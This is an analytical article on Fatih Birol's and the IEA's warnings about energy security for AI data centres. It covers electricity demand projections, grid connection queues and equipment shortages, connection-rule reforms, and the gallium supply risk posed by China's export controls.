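# Fatih Birol on energy security, grids and supply chains for the AI build-out

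## What Birol and the IEA say about energy security and AI

Fatih Birol, a Turkish economist, heads the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects energy data and advises governments. Since late 2024, he and the agency's analysts have warned that the build-out of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on grids that are slow to connect large new users, minerals refined mostly in one country, and energy companies vulnerable to cyberattacks. The build-out consists largely of data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, and those built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more.

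### The agency and its director

Oil-importing governments set up the IEA after the 1973 oil shock, and its strongest power still concerns oil. Members that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members can release stocks together in an emergency. They have no comparable obligation for electricity, transformers or minerals. In those areas the agency collects data, publishes analysis, holds meetings and recommends policies. When it published *Energy and AI* in April 2025, it had 32 members and 13 association countries, which have looser ties. The United States, Japan and most of Europe are members. China is only an association country, which limits what the agency can do about minerals.

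Birol runs the Secretariat, the staff who write the reports. He can bring ministers and chief executives together and publicize figures, but he cannot order a grid operator to connect anyone or a government to stockpile gallium.

The IEA has traditionally defined energy security as the uninterrupted availability of energy at an affordable price. That definition suits oil, which countries can stockpile. No country stores 90 days' worth of electricity, so for power systems it also matters how quickly supply recovers after a failure. A fuller definition is reliable access to energy at an affordable and fairly stable price, with the ability to recover quickly from shocks.

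### Birol's case, December 2024 to September 2026

Birol's campaign on AI began with the Global Conference on Energy and AI, which the IEA held in Paris on 4 and 5 December 2024. Technical experts met first, followed by senior figures from government and industry. Birol later called it the largest international gathering on the subject until then. The conference helped prepare for the French government's AI Action Summit two months later, and participants supplied data and comments for the IEA's first full report on energy and AI.

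At the summit in February 2025, Birol spoke to about 300 leaders, including Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi and Google's Sundar Pichai. "There is no AI without energy – specifically electricity," he told them, according to the IEA's account of the speech. He said companies would build thousands of data centres within five years, and that many projects could be delayed or even cancelled unless the energy industry, the technology sector and governments worked together on power infrastructure. Birol did not quantify this warning, which is about timing and does not imply that the world lacks energy.

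Two months later, in the foreword to *Energy and AI*, he turned the warning into advice under three "pillars":

- Countries should find the right mix of sources for the uninterrupted supply that data centres need. Birol lists renewables, natural gas, small modular reactors (nuclear reactors much smaller than today's usual designs) and advanced geothermal.
- They should invest faster in grids and make both data centres and the wider system more efficient and flexible, since "a sole focus on increasing electricity generation won't be enough".
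- Policy makers, technology companies and the energy industry should talk to each other more.

The last pillar is the least concrete, and the only one the IEA can deliver by itself. The foreword does not mention minerals or cyberattacks, although the final chapter has a section on the security of AI supply chains. Birol also made the qualification that electricity demand for AI is growing fast, but other sources of demand are growing faster.

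By November 2025 his subject had widened. In the foreword to that year's edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, its flagship annual study, he wrote that at no other time in recent decades had security tensions "applied to so many fuels and technologies at once". His list included oil and gas, electricity, critical minerals, data centres and AI. His main example was critical minerals, which matter to the economy or to security and whose supply is easy to disrupt. He wrote that a single country, which he did not name but is China, is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 energy-related strategic minerals. He recalled that the agency had pointed to the danger of disruption or "economic coercion" in 2021, and he now called it "a hard reality". His warning about minerals was a general one, and AI was one of several exposed sectors, alongside cars and defence.

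Birol's tone was more hopeful in April 2026, when the IEA published a second report on the subject, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). In the press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, he said that AI is "still an energy taker" but is "also becoming an energy maker". He meant that technology companies, besides consuming power, now push new energy technology forward, and he named next-generation reactors, flexible data centres and long-duration storage. There is evidence for this. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025 (long-term contracts to buy a plant's output). The renewable contracts are already equivalent to almost half of what data centres consume. Conditional agreements between data centre operators and small modular reactor projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024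 to 45 gigawatts a year later. But Spencer and Singh do not expect the first of those reactors until around 2030, so the nuclear part of Birol's claim is still a forecast.

In the same statement, Birol said that countries offering "secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity" would be a step ahead. Speed, which is not part of the traditional definition of energy security, may matter most of the three for AI, because a company with chips ready to install in 2027 gains little from a grid connection in 2032.

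On 4 September 2026 Birol spoke at a summit on online exports in Istanbul. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he repeated that there is no AI without electricity, and said that electricity supply, along with software, would be decisive in the AI competition, singling out the rivalry between the United States and China. He also said that five large American technology companies would invest $700 billion in data centres in 2026, more than the oil and gas sector invests. The figure matches the April report, in which IEA analysts put the capital spending of the largest technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. However, the analysts counted all capital spending by the five companies, not just spending on data centres, and compared it only with investment in oil and gas production, not with investment across the whole sector.

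### The demand projection

The warnings are based on a projection of how much electricity data centres will use. In April 2026 the IEA estimated that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030.

A terawatt-hour is an amount of energy, while a gigawatt is a rate of using it. One gigawatt running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh, so 485 TWh a year is a steady worldwide draw of about 55 gigawatts, and 950 TWh is about 108. The same arithmetic explains Birol's favourite comparison, between one data centre and 100,000 households. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 0.876 TWh a year, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours for each of those households. That is somewhat below the average for an American home and well above the European average.

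These numbers are small as a share of the world total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025. Data centres used about 1.7% of that, and the agency expects their share to reach around 3% in 2030. In the same update, it expects world consumption to grow by roughly 1,050 TWh a year in 2026 and 2027. Data centres would add about 93 TWh a year on average up to 2030, a little under a tenth of that growth. Birol's remark about other sources of demand holds in this sense. But data centre use grew much faster in percentage terms, by 17% in 2025 against 3% for all electricity.

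AI accounts for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides presented in June 2026, shows consumption by AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030 and consumption by conventional ones rising by 40%. Combined with the totals for both years, these rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, with the rise making up nearly three quarters of the whole increase.

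The projection is also cautious about growth. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 14% a year, less than in 2025. Tripling AI-focused consumption requires about 25% a year, half its 2025 growth rate of 50%. The analysts expect slower growth partly because of shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and chips, which they think make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. So the 950 TWh already includes some of the delay that Birol warns about, and demand could well be higher without these shortages. The analysts see room for consumption to follow a higher path after 2030 if the shortages ease.

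The figure has been fairly stable across publications. The Base Case, the central projection in *Energy and AI*, put it at about 945 TWh in 2030. The November 2026 World Energy Outlook projects roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). Part of the increase may be rounding, and the newer figure comes from a differently named scenario, so the increase is weak evidence that the agency has changed its view.

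Evans (2026) explains the Outlook's scenarios in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The Current Policies Scenario counts only measures that governments have already put into law or into force. The Stated Policies Scenario, the source of the 1,000 TWh, adds policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario works backwards from a limit of 1.5°C of warming in 2100. None of the IEA's scenarios is a forecast, according to the agency's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025).

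The label "stated policies" can mislead for data centres, because energy policy is only one of the things that decide how many of them companies build. According to the April analysis, construction has outgrown company balance sheets and now depends on capital markets, which makes it sensitive to investor sentiment. If sentiment worsened, that could make the projection wrong even if no government changed a policy.

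### The Middle East crisis and the autumn reports

The Hormuz crisis began in February 2026 after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026). In November it was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea exit from the Persian Gulf, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. By then the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply, close to a month of world consumption, and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Birol told Reuters that "the energy world will never be the same again."

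The oil and gas crisis affects AI indirectly. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest levels since the previous energy crisis, which raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. The agency's analysts noted in April that data centres have also come under attack in conflict zones. The longest-lasting effect may be on policy. Birol said that many countries had decided to "build energy at home" instead of importing it, which mostly means running cars, heating and factories on electricity. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reported that the agency had counted 25 countries with new electrification policies since February. Electric cars and heat pumps will need the same grids and much of the same equipment as data centres, so the queue for both will grow longer. Electrification also gives attackers more targets,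 and the agency listed cyberattacks on utilities among the new risks it brings.

The World Energy Outlook 2026, published on 19 November, is mainly about this shock. It has a chapter on energy security, *Implications for energy security and affordability* (2026). In its new Additional Response Case, governments react to Hormuz with faster electrification and efficiency measures, and oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in the Stated Policies Scenario. Even in the Stated Policies Scenario, electricity's share of final energy use rises from about 23% to nearly 30%. Evans notes that the main scenarios otherwise changed little from the year before.

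The Outlook projects large regional differences in how data centres will be powered. By 2030, it expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables to supply around 70% for data centres in the European Union (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). It also warns that the expansion is straining grids and disrupting equipment supply chains, and calls for more investment in grids. The IEA published a separate study of AI and data centres, *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, that autumn.

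### How to weigh the source

Both *Energy and AI* and *Key Questions* carry a notice that they reflect the views of the IEA Secretariat and not necessarily those of individual member countries. An IEA warning reported in the press therefore does not imply that any government has endorsed it. Birol's forewords and speeches are further removed from the analysis, because they are advocacy by the head of an organisation that wants governments to act and to keep consulting it. The $700 billion comparison shows how a careful finding can lose precision in a speech.

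The companies with most at stake also contributed to the reports or reviewed them. Google, Microsoft, Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy contributed to the 2025 study, and its reviewers included people from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Nvidia. Staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral reviewed the 2026 report, as did staff of GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, and Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers. A finding that grids are the bottleneck suits both technology firms, which gain if governments speed up grid connections, and equipment makers, which gain if governments spend more on grids.

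That is a reason to treat the findings with care, but hardly to dismiss them. The reviewers also included independent specialists, such as Jonathan Koomey, known for debunking inflated estimates of computing's electricity use, and Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental footprint at the AI company Hugging Face. Some findings are unwelcome to the industry, including the analysts' judgement that AI demand is too small to lift the energy sector as a whole. The larger weakness is probably that technology companies publish little about their energy use. The agency keeps asking them for more systematic disclosure, but it has to model much of what it reports and tracks construction by satellite.

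The first two of the warnings below appear in Birol's own statements. The third comes from the agency's analysts.

- Data centres go up faster than grids and the factories that equip them can respond, which by the agency's 2025 estimate puts about 20% of planned capacity at risk of delay.
- AI chips and power equipment depend on minerals that mostly one country refines, as China does with nearly all of the world's gallium, so an export ban or a trade dispute could hold up construction.
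- AI makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful while energy companies become more digital and so more exposed, and by the agency's count attacks on utilities had already tripled in four years.

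## Grid connection queues and the equipment shortage

Birol warned in February 2025 that AI projects could be delayed or even cancelled, because data centres can be built faster than the transmission lines they may need before they can operate. A company can build a data centre in about 18 months, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years.

### How a data centre joins the grid

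A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a given size. The operator's engineers then study whether the grid can carry the extra load safely and, if not, what upgrades it would need. New power plants and batteries need the same kind of study, so they compete for the same engineers, and the IEA notes that operators often lack resources and skilled workers. The connection queue is the list of all the projects waiting.

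The next step depends on whether existing lines have room. If they do, the developer pays for a high-voltage line from the site to the grid (usually at least two, in case one fails). Otherwise, the operator has to reinforce the wider network with new lines, substations and transformers (which step voltage up or down) before it can switch on the connection. A utility must serve the customers in its area, but it does not have to connect them immediately.

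Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives the construction time below. The other figures come from the IEA's 2025 and 2026 reports.

| What a project may wait for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Construction of the data centre | 12 to 18 months |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A new transmission line | 4 to 8 years in advanced economies, 2 to 4 in emerging ones |
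| A grid connection | 1 to 3 years on average in the United States, up to 7 in Northern Virginia, 5 to 7 in the United Kingdom, up to 10 in the Netherlands |

The contrast makes the grid look a little worse than it is, because the 18 months covers only construction. Getting from buying land to delivering a data centre can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A developer who applies for power when buying the land loses much less time than one who applies when construction starts.

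Faster paperwork helps up to a point. Britain's queue held many stalled power plant projects, and removing them frees places, but even a priority application has to wait when the grid is congested. According to the IEA, the cost of managing congestion tripled in Germany, the United States and Great Britain between 2019 and 2022. The cost fell in 2023 because gas became cheaper, while the physical volume of congestion in Germany and Britain kept rising.

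The equipment shortage adds to the wait. Transformer makers' order backlogs grew by more than 30% in 2024, and by then transformer prices had reached about 1.5 times their 2020 level. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Data centres are only part of the reason, since utilities want the same equipment to meet rising demand from other customers.

### Where the 20% comes from

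The IEA's *Energy and AI* concludes that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030. The estimate draws on several scenarios for how many sites might connect late, and on a location-by-location review of upcoming data centres, congestion levels, grid policies and connection times. The report does not accompany the figure with the spread between the scenarios or a typical length of delay, so a site that opens six months late may count the same as one that opens five years late. The 20% is an informed judgement of how much capacity is at risk of delay, and outsiders cannot check it closely.

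The Base Case already includes some delay from bottlenecks, but it is unclear how much of this 20% it covers. The agency's chart shows the 20% as part of the Base Case build-out, so the analysts had not already subtracted it. The most likely explanation is that the Base Case accounts for bottlenecks mainly through the number of AI servers the industry expects to ship, and assumes that most of the capacity at risk connects in time or that the servers go elsewhere. If all of the 20% were delayed past 2030, consumption would probably be below the projected 950 TWh and closer to the agency's Headwinds Case, in which electricity supply problems and disappointing AI revenues slow construction.

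The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (February 2026) reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects were stalled in connection queues worldwide. The total covers renewables, storage and large users, and the agency gives no share for data centres, but published figures suggest that most of it is not data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the entire American queue of large users at just over 500 GW in December 2025, which would be about a fifth of the total even if the IEA had counted all of it. The share may be rising, since the American figure had passed 1,000 GW by June, but Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the vast majority of those requests highly speculative.

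According to the same release, up to 1,600 GW of the stalled projects could join the grid in the near term if operators adopted grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors and controls that let existing lines carry more, and regulators allowed more flexible connections. The agency still wants annual grid investment to rise by 50% by 2030, so it does not offer these measures as a substitute for new lines. But 1,600 GW is nearly two thirds of the queue, so the estimate gives considerable support to people who blame the rules for using grids as much as the lack of grid capacity.

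### Could data centres simply use less at the peak?

Power systems run short in only a few hours a year, mostly during heat waves and cold spells. A data centre that agrees to draw less in those hours can join a system that lacks the capacity to supply it at peak demand. This arrangement, called a flexible or "non-firm" connection, lets the user connect sooner in exchange for accepting the cuts. A 2025 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute supports this approach, and the IEA cites the study and reached a similar result.

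The agency estimates that the existing American system could take up to 70 GW of new data centres if they cut their grid demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. That would cover all the large commercial data centres that the Base Case adds there by 2035. In China, 20 hours a year would be enough. Episodes of grid stress last three to five hours on average, and in half of those hours the grid could still deliver around four fifths of the usual supply, so being flexible for 1% of the hours means managing only 0.3% of the year's electricity.

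A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year, and 0.3% of that is about 2,600 MWh. The agency estimates that rescheduling AI work costs about $700 per MWh moved, because the operator must buy extra servers to catch up. Moving 2,600 MWh would therefore cost about $1.8 million a year. The data centre's servers, at up to $30,000 per kilowatt, cost up to $3 billion.

The $700 estimate is probably low for some operators. Spreading $30,000 over five years of constant running gives $685 per MWh, which suggests that the estimate is for extra servers that can catch up at any time of year. An operator that had to finish the work within a day would need more spare machines. But even at ten times the price, the annual bill would be about 0.6% of what the servers cost. Batteries are an alternative that costs about as much per MWh as the extra servers if they run for only 50 hours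 a year, and less than $100 if they also store and release power on ordinary days.

Flexibility looks cheap, and the IEA recommends it, with mostly practical reservations. Companies have little experience of moving AI work around to suit the grid, and those that host other firms' software have less control over when it runs. Backup generators could fill some gaps, but noise and air pollution rules usually restrict them.

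The method is also limited because the analysts counted a data centre as fitting the system if it did not raise system-wide peak demand. That test gives little indication of whether the lines into a crowded cluster such as Northern Virginia have room, and the agency adds that its result does not make grid reinforcement unnecessary. Flexibility probably does more to shorten the wait for new power plants than the wait for new lines.

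### Onsite gas

A developer can also build its own power plant and, in principle, skip the queue. The IEA counted 47 GW of onsite gas projects for data centres in the United States by June 2026. Its analysts think that 15 to 27 GW could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is sizeable compared with the growth in data centres' average worldwide draw, which the agency's projection implies will rise by about 53 GW between 2025 and 2030.

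The IEA says onsite gas may be no faster than a grid connection at scale. A single site can't draw on other power plants when a turbine fails, and the load from AI servers swings quickly, so the developer has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, or 130 to 170 MW for a 100 MW data centre. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so a developer who orders one today may just wait for a turbine instead of a grid connection. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building. Most data centre developers still prefer a grid connection.

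A campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, ran into several of these problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed it through public filings. The applicants planned two gas plants, each with emissions just under the threshold for stricter federal permitting, and state officials doubted that either would stay under it. One application left the turbine models open, "depending on availability for purchase". In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. State officials refused to let the planned gas pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

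This is one badly delayed project, and others may go better. The developers avoided the electricity queue, but they still needed permits, equipment and a pipeline, all of which also take time.

### Phantom demand and the risk of overbuilding

A third group of critics doubts that the queues reflect real demand. When waits are long and uncertain, developers apply in several places at once, or before they have land, money or a customer. In Texas, where record peak demand is 85 GW, connection requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. They reached more than 410 GW by April, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

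If planners believe such numbers, they build too much, and other customers pay. Grid operators in the United States and Western Europe usually recover the cost of wider upgrades from everyone's bills, although American regulators have begun to charge data centres a larger share. The IEA cites a finding by the European Union's agency for energy regulators that overestimating demand by 10% raises total grid costs by 10%. Politics adds to the risk of overbuilding. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that, after the American midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centre capacity faced new risk, much of it in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Utilities that build for those projects could end up with unneeded lines and power plants.

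The IEA accepts most of this. Its analysts say that project pipelines are an unreliable guide to future demand, and they base their projection on server shipments instead. They want developers to show evidence of commitment, sign long contracts and pay for a minimum share of the capacity they reserve. Once an operator grants a request, it holds that capacity for the customer even if it goes unused.

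Speculative requests make real projects wait longer by taking up engineers' time and places in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom, but the remaining 100 GW or so is still more than the state's record peak demand. The grid can be overbuilt in one county while projects in the next wait seven years to connect.

### New connection rules

Texas has tried to filter its queue through Senate Bill 6, which requires large users to document that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory cuts in supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings then began to slow, although the queue still grew by about 180 GW between January and April 2026.

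In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that major grid operators' rules for large users appeared inadequate for data centres, and ordered the operators to justify or change the rules. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that FERC's David LaCerte said the commission would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. Sorg and Paullin (2026) note in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted.

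Such rules proved hard to write in the following months. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, wanted the power to cut supply to large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. In November PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators proposed rules on flexibility and on users who bring their own generation, as Howland (2026) describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A one-year review would give developers an earlier answer but would not shorten their wait for transformers.

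Dublin took the bluntest approach and paused new data centre connections until 2030.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection, so the bottlenecks did not suddenly stop growth. This is weak evidence against the warning, because sites that opened in 2025 had probably secured their power years earlier. The agency's Lift-Off Case, in which companies adopt AI faster, also now stays closer to the Base Case before 2030.

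Of 110 data centres due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, according to the data firm Sightline Climate (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026). Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be delayed. At least 16 GW of capacity was due worldwide that year, but only 5 GW was under construction in February, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a source of power (Latitude Media, *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, 2026).

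Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the popular version of this finding, that half of America's 2026 capacity will come late or never. They argue that Sightline relies on announcements, many from inexperienced developers with no equipment on order. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its end-2026 forecast for North America by about 1% for data centres that the big technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to disparage cheaper ones. But it names sites and cites filings. It argues that announced projects often slip, while those with land, equipment and a signed connection agreement mostly do not, which fits both sets of numbers.

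*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by October at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year. Oracle had warned partners of a possible power delay at a New Mexico data centre but kept its official schedule.

None of these counts is a direct test of the 20% figure. Sightline's 26% for 2025 is numerically close, but it includes delays from every cause, counts projects rather than gigawatts, and covers a single year.

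### Other limits on building

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is also holding back data centre construction, and until late 2027 it may be a tighter limit than grids. Memory stocks fell from almost four months' worth in late 2024 to about three weeks' worth a year later. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the Base Case requires. Even without connection queues, companies could not fill many more data centres than the agency already expects.

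Money could run short as well. The agency's projection implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, much of it from capital markets. By October 2026, some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, were trading at distressed prices, according to 정. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labour threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

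These limits change at different speeds. A new memory factory takes about two years to start operating, and investors can change their minds within a week. A transmission line approved in 2026 may not carry power until 2034, so grids are likely to become a more important limit as the memory shortage eases.

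## Gallium and other minerals in chips and power equipment

A government can cut off exports of a mineral with a single notice, whereas grid delays build up over years. The danger comes from refining concentration, the share of a mineral's refining that takes place in one country, regardless of where it is mined. Laura Cozzi, who co-led the 2025 World Energy Outlook, wrote in RiEnergia that China leads in refining 19 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. More than half of the 20 minerals on the IEA's list face export controls, meaning bans or licence requirements. Data centres are most exposed to restrictions on gallium.

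### A by-product of aluminium

Gallium is a soft, silvery metal produced as a by-product of other metals, mainly aluminium. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Refineries dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to extract alumina (aluminium oxide), and some gallium dissolves too. A refinery with the right equipment can recover it from the liquid by ion exchange, in which a resin captures the gallium. Other plants then make the metal pure enough for chips. A little gallium also comes from zinc-processing residues.

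The world produced about 900 tonnes of low-purity gallium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). China made all of it except six tonnes from Russia and three from Japan. The world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, so geology does not explain China's share. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing the metal between 2013 and 2016.

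Gallium supply responds slowly to price because alumina companies make their money from alumina. They won't process more bauxite just because gallium costs more, so extra supply has to come from better recovery or from new equipment at refineries that now discard the metal. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates the short-run price elasticity of supply at 0.40. At that elasticity, doubling the price increases supply by only about a third (2^0.40 ≈ 1.32).

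### Gallium in power electronics

AI processors are mostly silicon. Gallium matters more in the equipment that supplies their electricity, usually as gallium nitride. A power converter changes voltage by switching current on and off very rapidly. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages, so converters made with them can be smaller and waste less power. Argus' *Gallium nitride to expand into auto industry* (2025) notes that server power supplies already contain these transistors.

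Denser server racks may increase the need. Infineon, a German chipmaker, expects the power draw of an AI rack to rise from around 120 kilowatts to 1 megawatt by the end of the decade, according to How2Power. Today's racks distribute power internally at 54 volts. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would carry about 18,500 amperes and, by NVIDIA's estimate, need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars. At 800 volts, the current would fall to 1,250 amperes. NVIDIA therefore plans to move to 800-volt direct current from 2027.

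The processors still need low voltages, so equipment inside the rack, where space is scarce, has to step the 800 volts down. STMicroelectronics' *800 V HVDC for AI data centers* describes a design that uses gallium nitride transistors to get from 800 volts to 50. Another part of the design uses silicon carbide, which contains no gallium. NVIDIA expects 800-volt distribution to need 45% less copper than the 415-volt alternating current it would replace, so the change could ease pressure on copper supplies while adding to pressure on gallium supplies.

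### How much data centres could need

The IEA's *Energy and AI* estimates the minerals needed for the growth in data centre capacity in 2030 as a share of total demand in 2024.

| Mineral | Main uses in data centres | Data centre demand in 2030 as a share of all 2024 demand | Share refined by the top three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, radio-frequency parts | Up to 11% | Over 90% |
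| Rare earths | Magnets in cooling fans and hard drives | Over 3% | Over 90% (magnet types) |
| Copper | Cables, switchgear, cooling | Up to 2% (512,000 tonnes) | Nearly 60% |
| Silicon | Processors, memory | Up to 2% (75,000 tonnes) | Over 90% |

The agency's web summary gives slightly different figures for gallium, with up to 10% of today's supply and a 95% Chinese share of refining. Schnebele's figure for China is 99%, but it covers only low-purity metal.

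The gallium estimate is uncertain. The analysts call the public data on minerals in data centres "very limited and often highly contradictory", and 11% is the top of their range. On Schnebele's production figures, 10% or 11% of the 2024 market is 85 to 93 tonnes. American manufacturers reported using only 19 tonnes in 2025 for all uses, from radar to lighting. Most server hardware comes from Asia, so this comparison doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. But manufacturers often grow gallium nitride as a thin layer on a wafer of another material, so each chip contains very little gallium, and the true need may well be much lower than estimated.

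Copper refining is less concentrated, but mines may not keep up with demand. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) projects a supply deficit of 25% in 2035, down from 30% in the previous edition. Copper makes up 10% to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, which are already in short supply. Transformers also need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose price doubled between 2021 and 2023.

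### If China stopped selling gallium

On the IEA's numbers, if China exported no gallium, refiners elsewhere would supply 5% of today's total, while data centres could need 10%. Even if data centres got all of that gallium, it would meet only half their need. On Schnebele's figure of 1% for supply from outside China, it would meet a tenth.

This arithmetic is incomplete. Some of the data centres are in China and would keep their supply. China accounts for about 28% of the data centre investment the IEA projected up to 2030. If gallium use follows spending, the rest of the world needs about 7% of today's supply, and the 5% would meet about 70% of that. Chinese factories could also keep exporting finished power converters, unless Beijing banned those too.

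Stocks would help only briefly, since American users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' worth. The Pentagon's stockpile contained no gallium in 2023, according to a Reuters report cited by the United Nations University (UNU). Japan recovers gallium from scrap, and a plant in New York reprocesses factory waste, but Schnebele records no American recovery from discarded products.

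The sum also leaves out idle and new refineries. Schnebele counts about 120 tonnes of nominal capacity outside China, more than the data centres would need, but most of it is in countries that no longer produce gallium. The USGS economists could not tell how soon those plants could restart.

### China's controls since 2023

China announced in July 2023 that exporters would need licences for gallium and for germanium, a metal used in optical fibre. The rule took effect in August. By December 2024, China had shipped neither metal directly to the United States since the start of the year, according to Chinese customs data cited by Fortune (2024).

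That month the Chinese government issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Under the second, China will not in principle permit any exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. By then the gallium price outside China had more than doubled since July 2023.

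The ban did not stop gallium from reaching the United States. Schnebele estimates that American imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, at an average price about 30% higher. Some of this gallium may have arrived after Beijing suspended the second clause in November 2025, but imports in the last weeks of the year are unlikely to account for the whole increase. Canada, Japan and Germany supplied two thirds of American imports between 2021 and 2024. None of them produces much new gallium, so at least some of what they sold probably came originally from China.

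The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier China's Ministry of Commerce extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the newspaper that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the extension roughly matched the timing of the trade truce between the two countries. It lasts two months, compared with a year for the first suspension, so American buyers have much less time to plan.

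Rare earth shortages have caused more visible damage. China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, and some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. The IEA's 2026 outlook describes those stoppages but names no data centre that stopped for lack of gallium.

### What a cut-off would cost

The USGS economists modelled a year in which China exported no gallium. They started from 2022, when China's net exports were 159 tonnes, worth roughly $70 million at American import prices. They subtracted whatever stocks and spare capacity could replace from the lost exports, then found the price at which demand would match the remaining supply. They put the price elasticity of demand at –0.53. In the model, the price outside China rises to about 2.6 times its old level, and the quantity available to buyers falls by 39.5% (2.6 to the power –0.53 is about 0.6).

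American GDP falls by $3.1 billion, or about 0.013%, in the central case, with a range from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Only 6% of the loss comes from higher prices, and the rest from goods that companies cannot make.

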